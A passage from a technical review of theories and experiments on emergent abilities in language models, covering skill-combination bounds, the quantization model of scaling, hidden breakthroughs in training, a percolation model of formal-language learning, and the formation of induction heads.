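With p = 0.01, the model needs about 69 steps for an even chance of having one basic ability, 157 for all three and 269 for all ten. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, so complicated combinations follow fairly soon after simple ones. The formula assumes that the model learns each basic ability in a single step, and its smooth curve is an average over many possible training runs. In any one run, the combined ability appears all at once, when the model learns the last basic ability it needs. A product of probabilities can therefore describe abrupt skills as well as gradual ones.

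### Skills and texts as a random graph

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out how skills spread as the loss falls, without describing training at all. They picture language as a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other, and a link wherever understanding a text requires a skill. They make four main assumptions:

- Each text requires k skills, drawn at random.
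- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text. In their example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who feared violence.
- A model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss, which is the part of the pre-training loss above the unavoidable uncertainty of the text.
- The excess loss falls with scale as published scaling laws describe.

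A model's competence on a skill is, roughly, its success rate on the texts that require it. Suppose that the model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of all texts. Nobody knows which texts these are, and they could all involve the same few skills. But because the links are random, no sizeable group of skills can have much more than its share of the mistakes. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in at most βθ of their texts, provided that

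H(θ) + kθ [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). The first term measures how many different sets of texts the mistakes could occupy. The second measures how unlikely it is that the links from any one such set fall so heavily on a fraction α of the skills. With eight skills per text and mistakes on 10% of texts, for example, the condition guarantees that 80% of skills have mistakes in no more than about 31% of their texts.

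The same argument covers combinations of skills. If the excess loss falls by a factor of m, the guarantee for sets of m skills becomes as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Arora and Goyal assume that a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, so pairs of skills would reach that level after one such increase and sets of four after two. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must combine skills in ways its training text never did.

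This theory explains how complex abilities can follow soon after simple ones, but it does not predict a sharp onset. Arora and Goyal think that most tasks improve gradually with scale and prefer the term "slow emergence". Their guarantee applies only once θ drops below 1, which they connect with the first signs of improvement on a task, but the guarantee is a lower bound, so the ability could begin earlier. The assumption that skills are drawn at random is also doubtful, since a text about debugging a program calls on related skills. Arora and Goyal deliberately leave out mechanism, so the theory is compatible with both accounts.

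### Do language models learn the parts first?

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the order in which language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn tasks. They chained simple tasks into composite ones, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", and recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy. The composite task reached that accuracy no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

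Finding that models learn the parts first is weak evidence that the scores on the parts multiply, because a two-step task would usually be harder than either step under any account. The exceptions suggest that a model sometimes solves a composite task without using the parts as the researchers defined them, or that the separate test of a part was harder than it looked. The checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, too far to tell whether a skill grew gradually or appeared suddenly between them. A stronger test would compare the score on the composite task with the product of the scores on its parts at every checkpoint.

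### Many small jumps that add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it. They call such an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, after the discrete packets of energy in physics. They propose that predicting text requires a great many quanta, that networks learn the most useful ones first, and that the frequency with which text calls on them follows a power law. The k-th quantum then matters for a fraction p_k of predictions, where

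p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, its loss is a plus (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the quanta it still lacks. Adding up k^−(α+1) from n + 1 onwards gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so

L_n ≈ a + C n^−α

where C is a constant. The loss follows a smooth power law even though the model learns every quantum in one jump. Each jump is tiny, because the next quantum removes only about α/n of the remaining excess loss. If α is 0.083 and the model has learned 10,000 quanta, that is less than a thousandth of one per cent.

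The number of quanta a model learns, n, depends on its size and its data. If each quantum uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If the model needs τ examples to learn a quantum, the last one it can learn from D examples satisfies D p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this reasoning to training on repeated text, where further passes add no new rare skills.

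Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on a dataset they had built to fit its assumptions, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, a small network receives 100 bits and must compute whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

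The evidence from language models is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not fit the curve, and they left it out. On some individual tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, while on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens in the second group depends on many quanta, but this is hard to test because it could explain almost any smooth curve. They acknowledge that the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

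They then looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push its weights in similar directions during training, assuming that the model uses the same parts to predict them. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, every token continued a number sequence. If quanta follow the expected power law, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That range is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the agreement is weak support. The groups also come from a fully trained model, so they can't show whether it learned each skill abruptly.

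Other theories also produce power laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with more training data, using two properties of text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions closely matched results from GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two text datasets. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents for model size and data as the quantization model in one limiting case, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so we can't tell from the exponents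 whether learning is abrupt.

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a model learns is discrete. They say this is probably their riskiest assumption, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt learning beneath a smooth loss curve. Averaging can hide it in two ways, because different examples improve at different times and because one example may depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, therefore splits the loss by example and then by direction in weight space. A model's weights define a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and training moves that point. The method has three steps:

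1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction along which the loss curves most sharply. Keep it only if movement along it lowers the average loss over the whole run.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss by the distance the weights moved between two checkpoints. Add a correction for curvature, and sum the results over training.
3. Group together examples whose loss changes in a similar way along the same direction.

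For example, if the slope along one direction is −2 and the weights move by 0.1 in that direction, the example's loss changes by about −0.2. Movement along another direction might add 0.15. The ordinary loss then falls by only 0.05, and neither change can be seen from that number.

The researchers validated POLCA on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, because they could work out from each sum which digits of the answer required a carry. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit, but carries made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, carries made up 97% of the best group, which contained about three-quarters of the relevant carries.

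They next trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These results are harder to check than those for the carries, because the researchers chose the final labels by reading examples from each group.

In the addition model, 35.5% of POLCA groups had a "hidden breakthrough", compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This is weaker evidence for abrupt learning than it seems, because the formula marks the point of greatest acceleration in each curve, and even a gentle curve has one. A breakthrough counts as hidden if that point comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. The 35.5% could therefore include groups whose curves changed late but gradually, although the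 graphs do show steep changes for some groups.

With random directions, carries still made up 90% of the best group, so the carry result is fairly robust. But only 3% of groups had a hidden breakthrough, so the late breakthroughs depend on looking along particular directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues have so far applied the method only to small models, because it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation. To connect a direction with a mechanism, researchers would have to undo the movement along it and see whether the model stops carrying correctly.

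### How to tell the two explanations apart

Two hypothetical models each learn 1,000 equally important skills over 100,000 steps. In the first, every skill rises steadily from 0 to 100%. In the second, each skill jumps from 0 to 100% at a random moment. Halfway through, the first model has every skill at 50%, and the second has fully learned about half of its skills. If the loss depends only on the average skill level, the two loss curves are practically identical.

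Even on tasks that need three skills, both models average about 12.5%. But the first model solves each task on about one attempt in eight, while the second always solves about one task in eight and never solves the others. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a benchmark that allows only one attempt per question. They have to follow individual tasks through a single training run, with closely spaced checkpoints and a continuous metric, because averaging over tasks or runs would hide the difference.

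In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) made this kind of measurement on artificial tasks. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks, and the fall in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single task. They then built tasks that each combine two parities, where the answer is 0 if both parities are 1 and 1 otherwise. On one of these tasks, the loss paused near half a bit after the network learned one parity, and collapsed when it learned the other. Half a bit is the expected loss at that stage, because the known parity determines the answer in half of the cases and leaves two equally likely answers in the rest.

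Both explanations apply to this task, since it needs two skills and the network learned each of them abruptly. If both skills had grown gradually, the loss would have fallen without levelling off. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language, and they accept that complex skills may develop gradually there.

As in grokking, a sharp drop in the loss on a single skill can come from a circuit that was already growing. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, describes a network in which the strength of each skill follows an S-shaped curve. On a standard curve of this kind, a skill that starts at a millionth of its full strength takes as long to reach 1% as it does to go from 1% to 99%. Because the network has a function for each skill built in from the start, it can illustrate the strengthening account but can't test it against the alternative.

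*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports something similar in trained models, which gradually learned internal features while their performance was still poor and then suddenly mastered the whole task. Ablating such features during the plateau would show whether they already contribute to the answer. In the three-skill example, at step 10,000, disabling the model's ability to calculate would lower its score from 0.1% to zero, which few benchmarks could detect. But the log-probability of the correct answer would fall sharply. This test is easiest to run on artificial languages, where researchers know in advance which skills the text requires.

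## What does a model trained on a formal language learn just before its abilities jump?

A formal language is an artificial language whose sentences a program generates from explicit rules, so researchers can test a model on each rule separately throughout training.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and three colleagues trained small transformers on a formal language. The models' scores on two tasks rose suddenly, each time shortly after the models had learned a general rule of the language. The researchers explain one of these rises with percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered links in a network join into one large cluster. Their theory predicts fairly well how the start of that rise shifts when the language gets bigger, but it is much less informative about what changes inside the model.

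### A language with two kinds of rule

The grammar determines the order of the parts of speech. Every sentence has a subject phrase and a randomly generated verb phrase. In 40% of cases, the verb phrase is a linking verb and a descriptor, as in "is tall". In another 40%, it is a verb, a preposition and an object, as in "walked to library". In the remaining 20%, it is two verb phrases joined by a conjunction. Sentences have between 4 and 75 tokens.

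Grammar alone would allow nonsense such as "tall telephone slowly walked to short building", so Lubana and colleagues added type constraints, which determine which words can occur together. Descriptive constraints link entities (the subjects and objects) with descriptors such as "tall". Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb. In the base setting, the language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. If "man" and "lawyer" belong to the class of humans, both can be tall, even if "tall" appears with only one of them in the training sentences.

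Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 valid pairs, but the training sentences use only a random 15% of them. On average, an entity appears with 270 properties, and two entities of the same class share about 40 of them. A model can use these overlaps to group entities by class, and then accept valid pairs it has never seen.

The models learned three tasks. The examples here use English words, whereas the actual tokens have names like "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

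- Free generation (80% of the training data): write any valid sentence, such as "tall man slowly walked to small library".
- Unscrambling (10%): put "library, walked, small, tall, to, man, slowly" back into the order of that sentence.
- Conditional generation (10%): write a valid sentence that contains "man" and "walked".

Each model was a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. It trained for up to 100,000 iterations, each on 128 new sentences, and the researchers averaged their results over three seeds. Sentences almost never repeat, so the model cannot begin by memorising a fixed training set, as networks do in grokking.

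### What counts as a structure?

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only if it improves nonlinearly, together with performance on several tasks, as the model learns a structure underlying its data. Testing this requires what physicists call an order parameter, a measured quantity that tracks whether a given structure has formed. In a freezing liquid, for example, it can measure how regularly neighbouring particles are arranged, which increases as the crystal forms. For their language, Lubana and colleagues use the share of generated sentences that are grammatical and the share that satisfy the type constraints as order parameters.

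They deliberately leave the word "structure" informal. The 2024 version of their work gives the example of attention heads that support in-context learning, so a structure could be a part of the network. The 2025 conference version instead refers to "regularities" in the data and gives the example of learning that context matters. Under the revised wording, an ability can be emergent whatever happens inside the network, so meeting the definition isn't evidence for the new-mechanism account.

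### Three phases of training

| Start of phase | What the model learns | Effect on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 iterations | Grammar | Unscrambling puts more words in the right place, but both tasks remain poor |
| About 1,000 iterations | Relative constraints, which go from almost never satisfied to almost always | Soon afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly |
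| About 10,000 iterations | Descriptive constraints, after a plateau slightly above 10% | After a short delay, both tasks begin to improve again |

The model got better at satisfying relative constraints just as the share of grammatical sentences reached its maximum. Unscrambling then improved, mainly on sentences with a verb and an object, which the model could unscramble without knowing which descriptors suit which entities. On descriptive constraints, the model was still close to guessing. With 10 classes of equal size, a random descriptor is valid for a given entity one time in ten.

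All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these results, because the loss on the separate tasks also dropped at the boundaries between phases. The drop at the start of the third phase was small, however, and Lubana and colleagues report that the corresponding rise in per-token accuracy is visible only on an enlarged graph.

A structure and an ability could appear at about the same time by coincidence. To test the connection, the researchers trained models on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 descriptive properties. The models learned the grammar and the relative constraints at the same point in every language, and unscrambling of sentences with a verb and an object hardly changed. Adding descriptive properties delayed only the descriptive constraints and the unscrambling of sentences that depend on them. This is much better evidence than the match in timing, because changing one structure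 affected unscrambling only where the task required that structure.

### Does the model go beyond the pairs it has seen?

Late in the third phase, the model satisfied descriptive constraints 30–35% of the time. Lubana and colleagues argue that a model that had only memorised pairs could not score so highly. They estimate that a quarter of all sentences describe an entity, so after 10,000 iterations the model has seen about 320,000 descriptions. If it must see a pair four times to remember it, it can have memorised at most 80,000 pairs, or 5% of the 1.62 million valid ones. Guessing would add another 10%, bringing its score to about 15%, close to the observed plateau.

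By the end of training, a memorising model could have learned every pair that occurs in the training sentences. It would then score about 25% (15% from memory and 10% from guessing). This is the fairer comparison for the late results, which are still higher at 30–35%.

But the limit of 25% applies only if the researchers choose the entity and the descriptor and ask whether the pair is valid. In free generation, the model chooses both. If it had memorised ten valid descriptors for each entity and used no others, it would satisfy the constraints every time. Even if it used descriptors as often as the training text does, a model that had memorised a third of the pairs in that text would score about 40%, because it would choose a memorised pair about a third of the time and guess correctly on a tenth of the rest.

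A different measurement is better evidence of generalisation. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two sets of sentences, one built from pairs in the training data and the other from any valid pairs, 85% of which never occur in training. The first set was only very slightly more probable. A model that had only memorised its training pairs should have given the second set a much lower probability. The difference would be easier to interpret if it were measured on the descriptor alone, because the descriptor is only one of several tokens in a sentence.

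### How scattered pairs join into one cluster

The percolation theory represents the pairs that the model has seen as a bipartite graph, a network with two sets of points in which every link runs from one set to the other. Here the two sets are entities and properties, and each link marks a pair that has occurred in a training sentence. Lubana and colleagues illustrate this with a small example, in which 1 marks a pair that has occurred:

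| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No sentence describes a lawyer as stoic. But lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic, so three links connect "lawyer" with "stoic". No chain of links connects "lawyer" with "ring". Matrix multiplication finds these connections. If D is the table above and Dᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, then

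T⁽ⁿ⁾ = (DDᵀ)ⁿD

counts the routes of 2n + 1 links between each entity and each property. For n = 1, the rows of the result are (3, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The entry for "lawyer" and "stoic" has gone from 0 to 1, and the entry for "lawyer" and "ring" stays at 0 however large n becomes.

With few links, the graph consists of many small clusters, and the model can infer very little beyond the pairs it has seen. As links accumulate, the clusters merge. Above a certain density, called the percolation threshold, one cluster contains a large share of all the points. Lubana and colleagues propose that the model begins to accept unfamiliar pairs in general at this threshold.

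The threshold follows from a short argument. Suppose that each of the |E| entities has a link to each of the |K| properties with probability p. Follow a link from an entity to a property. On average, that property has links to p(|E| − 1) other entities, and each of those has links to p(|K| − 1) other properties. One step out and back therefore leads from one property to

p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)

further properties. If this number is below 1, the chain soon dies out and the cluster stays small. If it is above 1, the cluster keeps growing until it takes in a large part of the graph. The threshold is the value of p at which the number equals 1, so

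p_c = 1/√((|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)) ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

The argument leaves out chains that loop back on themselves, which are rare while clusters are small. The graph has |E||K| possible pairs, so the number of links at the threshold is about √(|E||K|).

One class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its threshold is 1/√162,000, or about 0.0025. It reaches that threshold with only about 400 links among the 162,000 possible pairs. An entity then has 4.5 links on average, but most properties have none.

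Above the threshold, the large cluster grows continuously as links are added. In a very large graph with the same average numbers of links, 10% more links than the threshold requires would put about 28% of the entities and 7% of the properties in the cluster, so it would connect only about 2% of all entity-property pairs. With twice the threshold number of links, it would contain 96% of the entities and 35% of the properties, and connect a third of all pairs. In a class with only 90 entities, chance would make the exact starting point less clear.

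### Does the onset move as the theory predicts?

The model sees more pairs as training continues. If it needs about √(|E||K|) of them before the onset, and the number of entities |E| stays the same, the number of iterations before the onset should grow in proportion to √|K|. Doubling the number of properties |K| should then multiply the iterations by √2, or about 1.41.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by dividing the number of iterations by a power of |K| and redrawing the curves for all the languages. If the power is right, the curves should bend at the same place.

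| What the researchers measured | Power of \|K\| that aligns the onsets | Effect of doubling the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive constraints in free generation | 0.5 | Onset 1.4 times later |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences, 900 entities | 1.5 | Onset 2.8 times later |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences, 1,800 entities | About 2 | Onset 4 times later |

The result for descriptive constraints matches the prediction, and the same power also fit the results when the researchers doubled the number of entities or used 2 classes instead of 10. But they tried only two values of |E|, the number of entities, so the predicted dependence on |E| remains largely untested.

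The theory does not account for unscrambling, and the researchers cannot explain the power of 1.5 or why it rises towards 2 with twice as many entities. The value is unlikely to be an accident of the method, because they got 1.4 when they instead located the bend in each curve and fitted a line through the results. They suggest that the model has to learn a separate circuit for unscrambling, in addition to the grammar and type constraints, and that the time this takes depends on the complexity of the language.

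Unscrambling is the task in the study that most resembles an emergent ability in a large language model, and Wei and colleagues included a version of it among their examples. The gap between the two onsets widens as the language grows. If learning the descriptive constraints were all that delayed unscrambling, the onsets should move together, so something else must cause much of the delay.

The choice of metric also affects the result. When the researchers measured how highly the model ranked valid descriptors during unscrambling, the bends lined up approximately with a power of 0.5. When they measured the log-probability of the whole correct sentence, lining up the bends required a power of 2. Both measures are continuous or nearly so, and they came from the same training runs. The percolation theory describes whether the model treats an entity and a property as members of one class. The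 ranking of descriptors is closer to this than the log-probability is, so the pattern gives the theory some support. The difference between the metrics also means that "the onset of unscrambling" can refer to several points in training.

### When should the onset come?

The theory predicts how the onset moves, but not the iteration at which it occurs. If a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, each batch of 128 contains about 32 descriptions, or roughly 3 for each class. The model would then have seen 400 different pairs in a class after about 125 iterations, when it is still learning the grammar. In the experiments, performance on the descriptive constraints began to improve at about 10,000 iterations, roughly 80 times as many.

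A model might need to encounter a pair several times before it learns the link. If it needs four encounters, as Lubana and colleagues assume when they estimate memorisation, it would learn 400 links in a class after about 7,300 iterations, which is much closer to the observed onset. But the same assumption changes the predicted scaling, because any one pair repeats less often in a larger language. Doubling the number of properties would then delay the onset by about 80% instead of 41%, so the onset would scale with the number of properties to a power of about 0.85.

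The experiments are not ideal for separating these predictions, because the largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest. Over that range, the onset should come 1.6 times later under the square-root law and 2.3 times later under the version with four sightings. For the probability of a valid descriptor, powers between 0.5 and 1 gave the best overall match between the curves, but 0.5 aligned the onsets better. The results favour the square root, but a wider range of languages would make a much stronger test.

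The curves also rise more slowly than the theory suggests. If the threshold lies at 10,000 iterations and the number of links keeps growing in proportion to training, the large cluster should connect almost 90% of the pairs in a class by 100,000 iterations. The model reached only 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues note that their scores need not rise in proportion to the size of the cluster, and that the theory is exact only if the model can make inferences through chains of any length. Even so, the data may connect two words long before the model uses the connection.

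### Is anything new forming inside the network?

Both order parameters in this study measure the model's behaviour. One is based on a parsing program that checks whether each generated sentence fits the grammar, and the other on a lookup of whether the sentence's words can go together. The analogy to physics is therefore looser than it seems, because physicists measure the arrangement of the particles themselves. Krakauer and colleagues would ask for a measure closer to the physicists', a small set of internal variables that predicts what the model does.

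Lubana and colleagues did not measure the size of the largest cluster in the model either, and they say that cluster membership is difficult to define for a network in training. In their theory, the graph records which pairs have occurred in the training text, so the large cluster would form even if the model learned nothing from the text.

A model could store the links in several ways. Its vectors for "man" and "lawyer" might slowly become more similar as the two words appear with the same properties. The part that chooses descriptors could then improve gradually without changing how it works, as the strengthening account holds. Alternatively, the model might form a new attention head that looks up the subject's class before it chooses a descriptor. Both mechanisms could produce the same measured scores.

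If the network contained something like the graph, percolation would mostly support the strengthening account. Links and small clusters would exist before the threshold, and each would already help with a few unfamiliar pairs. A probe could detect them, and removing them would lower the probability of some correct answers. The large cluster would be new, but it would form when existing clusters merged, without any new kind of component.

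The transition in the theory still differs from an ability that is simply the product of several gradually improving skills, which grows from the beginning, however slowly. In a very large graph, the share of points in the largest cluster is practically zero until the threshold, then grows gradually. Because this transition is continuous, it also fits poorly with the 2025 conference version of the definition, which requires a "discontinuous" improvement.

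The study's only evidence about the model's internals comes from attention patterns. The researchers recorded these every 1,000 iterations and averaged them over 100 sentences of the same grammatical form. Attention was diffuse at the start and had concentrated on a few tokens by 1,000 iterations. The recordings are too far apart to show what attention looked like at 100 iterations, when the model began to write grammatical sentences.

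For sentences with a verb and an object, the attention patterns changed little after about 5,000 iterations, except that the heads put more weight on the tokens they already attended to. Objects attended strongly to the verb, as expected if the model uses the verb to choose a suitable object. The later increase in weight fits the strengthening account, but the patterns could have formed at any time in the few thousand iterations before it, including at the onset.

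In descriptive sentences, attention from the linking verb and the descriptor to the subject stayed low until after 30,000 iterations, then rose substantially. This looks more like a new mechanism, since a model needs information about the subject to choose a valid descriptor. Lubana and colleagues note that other scores also change in this range. But performance on the descriptive constraints began to improve at about 10,000 iterations, so the later shift in attention cannot have started that improvement, though it may have contributed to the gains that followed.

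Attention might change late because it learns after the output layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves that, in transformers learning formal languages, the attention module can learn in a single step provided that the output layer has been updated first. A similar delay in the small transformers would explain the order of events, but averaged attention patterns are not enough to establish it. Ablating the attention from descriptors to subjects at 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 iterations would show when the model begins to depend on it.

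### Other grammars

Later work on formal languages shows that a model can go through distinct stages for reasons other than percolation. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers on grammars with randomly chosen rules. Each grammar produced four-token sentences in two steps, so every token had a sibling from the same step. They controlled how sparse the grammar was and calculated exactly how well a model could predict each token from part or all of the context.

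In dense grammars, the model learned to predict a token from its sibling after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size V, and to use the full context after a number proportional to V³. Doubling the vocabulary therefore doubles the time to the first improvement and multiplies the time to the second by eight, which lengthens the plateau between them. In sparse grammars, the loss fell in a single stage with no plateau.

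These results make it harder to recognise percolation from how an onset scales. For grammars with a single step, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found exponents of 1 and 1/2, and they derived both from a linear model trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights. Lubana and colleagues also used Adam, but their square-root law concerns the number of properties rather than the vocabulary of a random grammar, so the derivation does not directly apply to it. Still, a square root can evidently arise from the way a simple model learns, without any cluster forming. A more specific test of percolation would keep the number of words fixed and change only how the links are arranged, for instance by dividing a class into groups with no properties in common.

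*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) connects learning in stages with inside-outside computation. The inside-outside algorithm is a standard way to work out the probable structure of a sentence by combining evidence from within each phrase with evidence from the words around it. Identifying such a computation addresses the question of mechanism more directly than a grammaticality score does, because researchers can look for its intermediate results in the network.

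*From Approximation to Emergence* applies percolation theory to a graph of regularities that the model has already learned, with links between regularities that can be combined. In this version, an ability appears when a usable cluster of linked regularities covers what the task requires. Because the graph describes the model instead of the training text, it would be directly relevant to the two accounts, but researchers would need a way to identify its points and links in a real network.

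*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) uses percolation to describe the geometry of a dataset and the kinds of features a network learns from it, but does not address the onset of abilities. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* comes closest to applying percolation to the network's internals. It models training as parts of the network merging in blocks, with each merger producing a spike in the variance of an order parameter. However, these mergers make the network simpler, and the paper does not link them to an ability such as unscrambling.

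### From formal languages to ordinary text

Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for similar structures in the public checkpoints of Pythia, but leave this to future work. The main difficulty is that their best evidence came from changing the number of properties and retraining, while the checkpoints of a finished model all come from training on the same text. A partial substitute would be to count how many entity–property pairs each topic in that text has contributed by each checkpoint, and test whether generalisation begins later for topics with more entities and properties.

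The checkpoints would also have to be close together. In the small transformers, all three phases began within the first 10,000 iterations, but Liu and colleagues used only about 20 checkpoints per model from as much as a trillion tokens of training.

The onset may also be less distinct in ordinary text, where some words occur with many others and most occur with few. Lubana and colleagues cite a result for graphs with similarly uneven links. If the share of points with k links falls as k^−γ, with γ between 3 and 4, the large cluster grows as (p − p_c)^β above the threshold p_c, where β = 1/(γ − 3). When links are spread evenly, β is 1 and the curve bends sharply at the threshold. With γ = 3.5, β is 2, so the cluster grows with the square of the distance from the threshold and the curve has no sharp bend. Researchers who looked only for a sharp bend could therefore miss a percolation transition.

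Separate evidence suggests that models of ordinary text pass through similar stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) analyses 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint, including Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The study also includes newly trained models based on a transformer, Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. The behavioural phases were consistent across all of these models.

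Mamba and RWKV lack a transformer's attention heads, so phases they share with transformers cannot depend on those heads. A more likely cause is the order in which regularities become learnable from text, which agrees with Lubana and colleagues' finding that changing the data moves the onset. But different architectures could still build different circuits that do the same job at the same stage, and a consistent sequence of behaviour would not show whether those circuits were new.

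The term "phase transition" can make such results seem more conclusive than they are. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a warning that deep learning takes place far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor for a qualitative change in training. The study detects this change from statistics of the model's output. To find out whether new mechanisms form inside a transformer at such a point, researchers have to follow its individual attention heads through training.

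## Do new attention heads form when in-context learning and grammar appear?

Researchers have tracked attention heads through training most closely for two abilities, in-context learning and grammar. A model learns in context when it uses earlier parts of the text, such as a few worked examples, to predict what comes next without any change to its weights. For both abilities, heads began to attend to different tokens during a short period of training, and the ability improved at the same time or soon afterwards. That timing fits the view that emergent abilities rest on new mechanisms, but the evidence that the heads cause the improvement is much stronger for small models than for large ones.

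### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a model reads "a blue bird sang to a blue" and has to predict the next word. It can get "bird" from a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later layer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the computation into five steps:

1. At "bird", the previous-token head attends to the word before it, "blue".
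2. The head copies the identity of "blue" into the vector at "bird". That vector now records both the word itself and the word that came before it.
3. The induction head reads the right part of each vector. It makes its query from the current word and its keys from the marks of the previous-token head, and it takes the content to copy from the words themselves.
4. At the second "blue", the query matches the key at "bird", so the induction head puts most of its attention there.
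5. The induction head copies "bird" to the output, which raises its probability.

The same steps work for any pair of words, even one that never occurred in training. But in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found signs that GPT-2 can also continue a repeated sequence using a different circuit. In that circuit, the earlier head, at the second "blue", looks up the position of the first "blue". The induction head then attends to the position right after it.

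Researchers therefore usually identify induction heads by their behavior. They show the model a string of random tokens twice and, during the second copy, measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head make the attended token more probable. Researchers can use an induction score like this to tell when a head starts behaving this way, but not how much of the circuit was already in place.

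### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 language models at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A model that uses context well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th because it has more preceding text to use.

Until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, this difference was less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, so a model typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. The measure is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the rise.

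Induction heads formed in the same window, 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. The loss also fell faster for a short time, producing a small bump in its curve. Most new circuits would affect too few predictions to visibly change the average loss, so the bump suggests a widespread change.

Changes in individual predictions provide more specific evidence. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times. An induction head would produce both changes, whereas a general improvement in prediction would not normally make "Potter" less likely.

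All of this is evidence from timing. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to see whether the onset would move. Models with a single layer never developed much in-context learning, as expected if it depends on two heads in different layers. The researchers then let every head mix the key at each position with the key from the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

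During training, the model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, a head can look for "the word after blue" without relying on a previous-token head. Single-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

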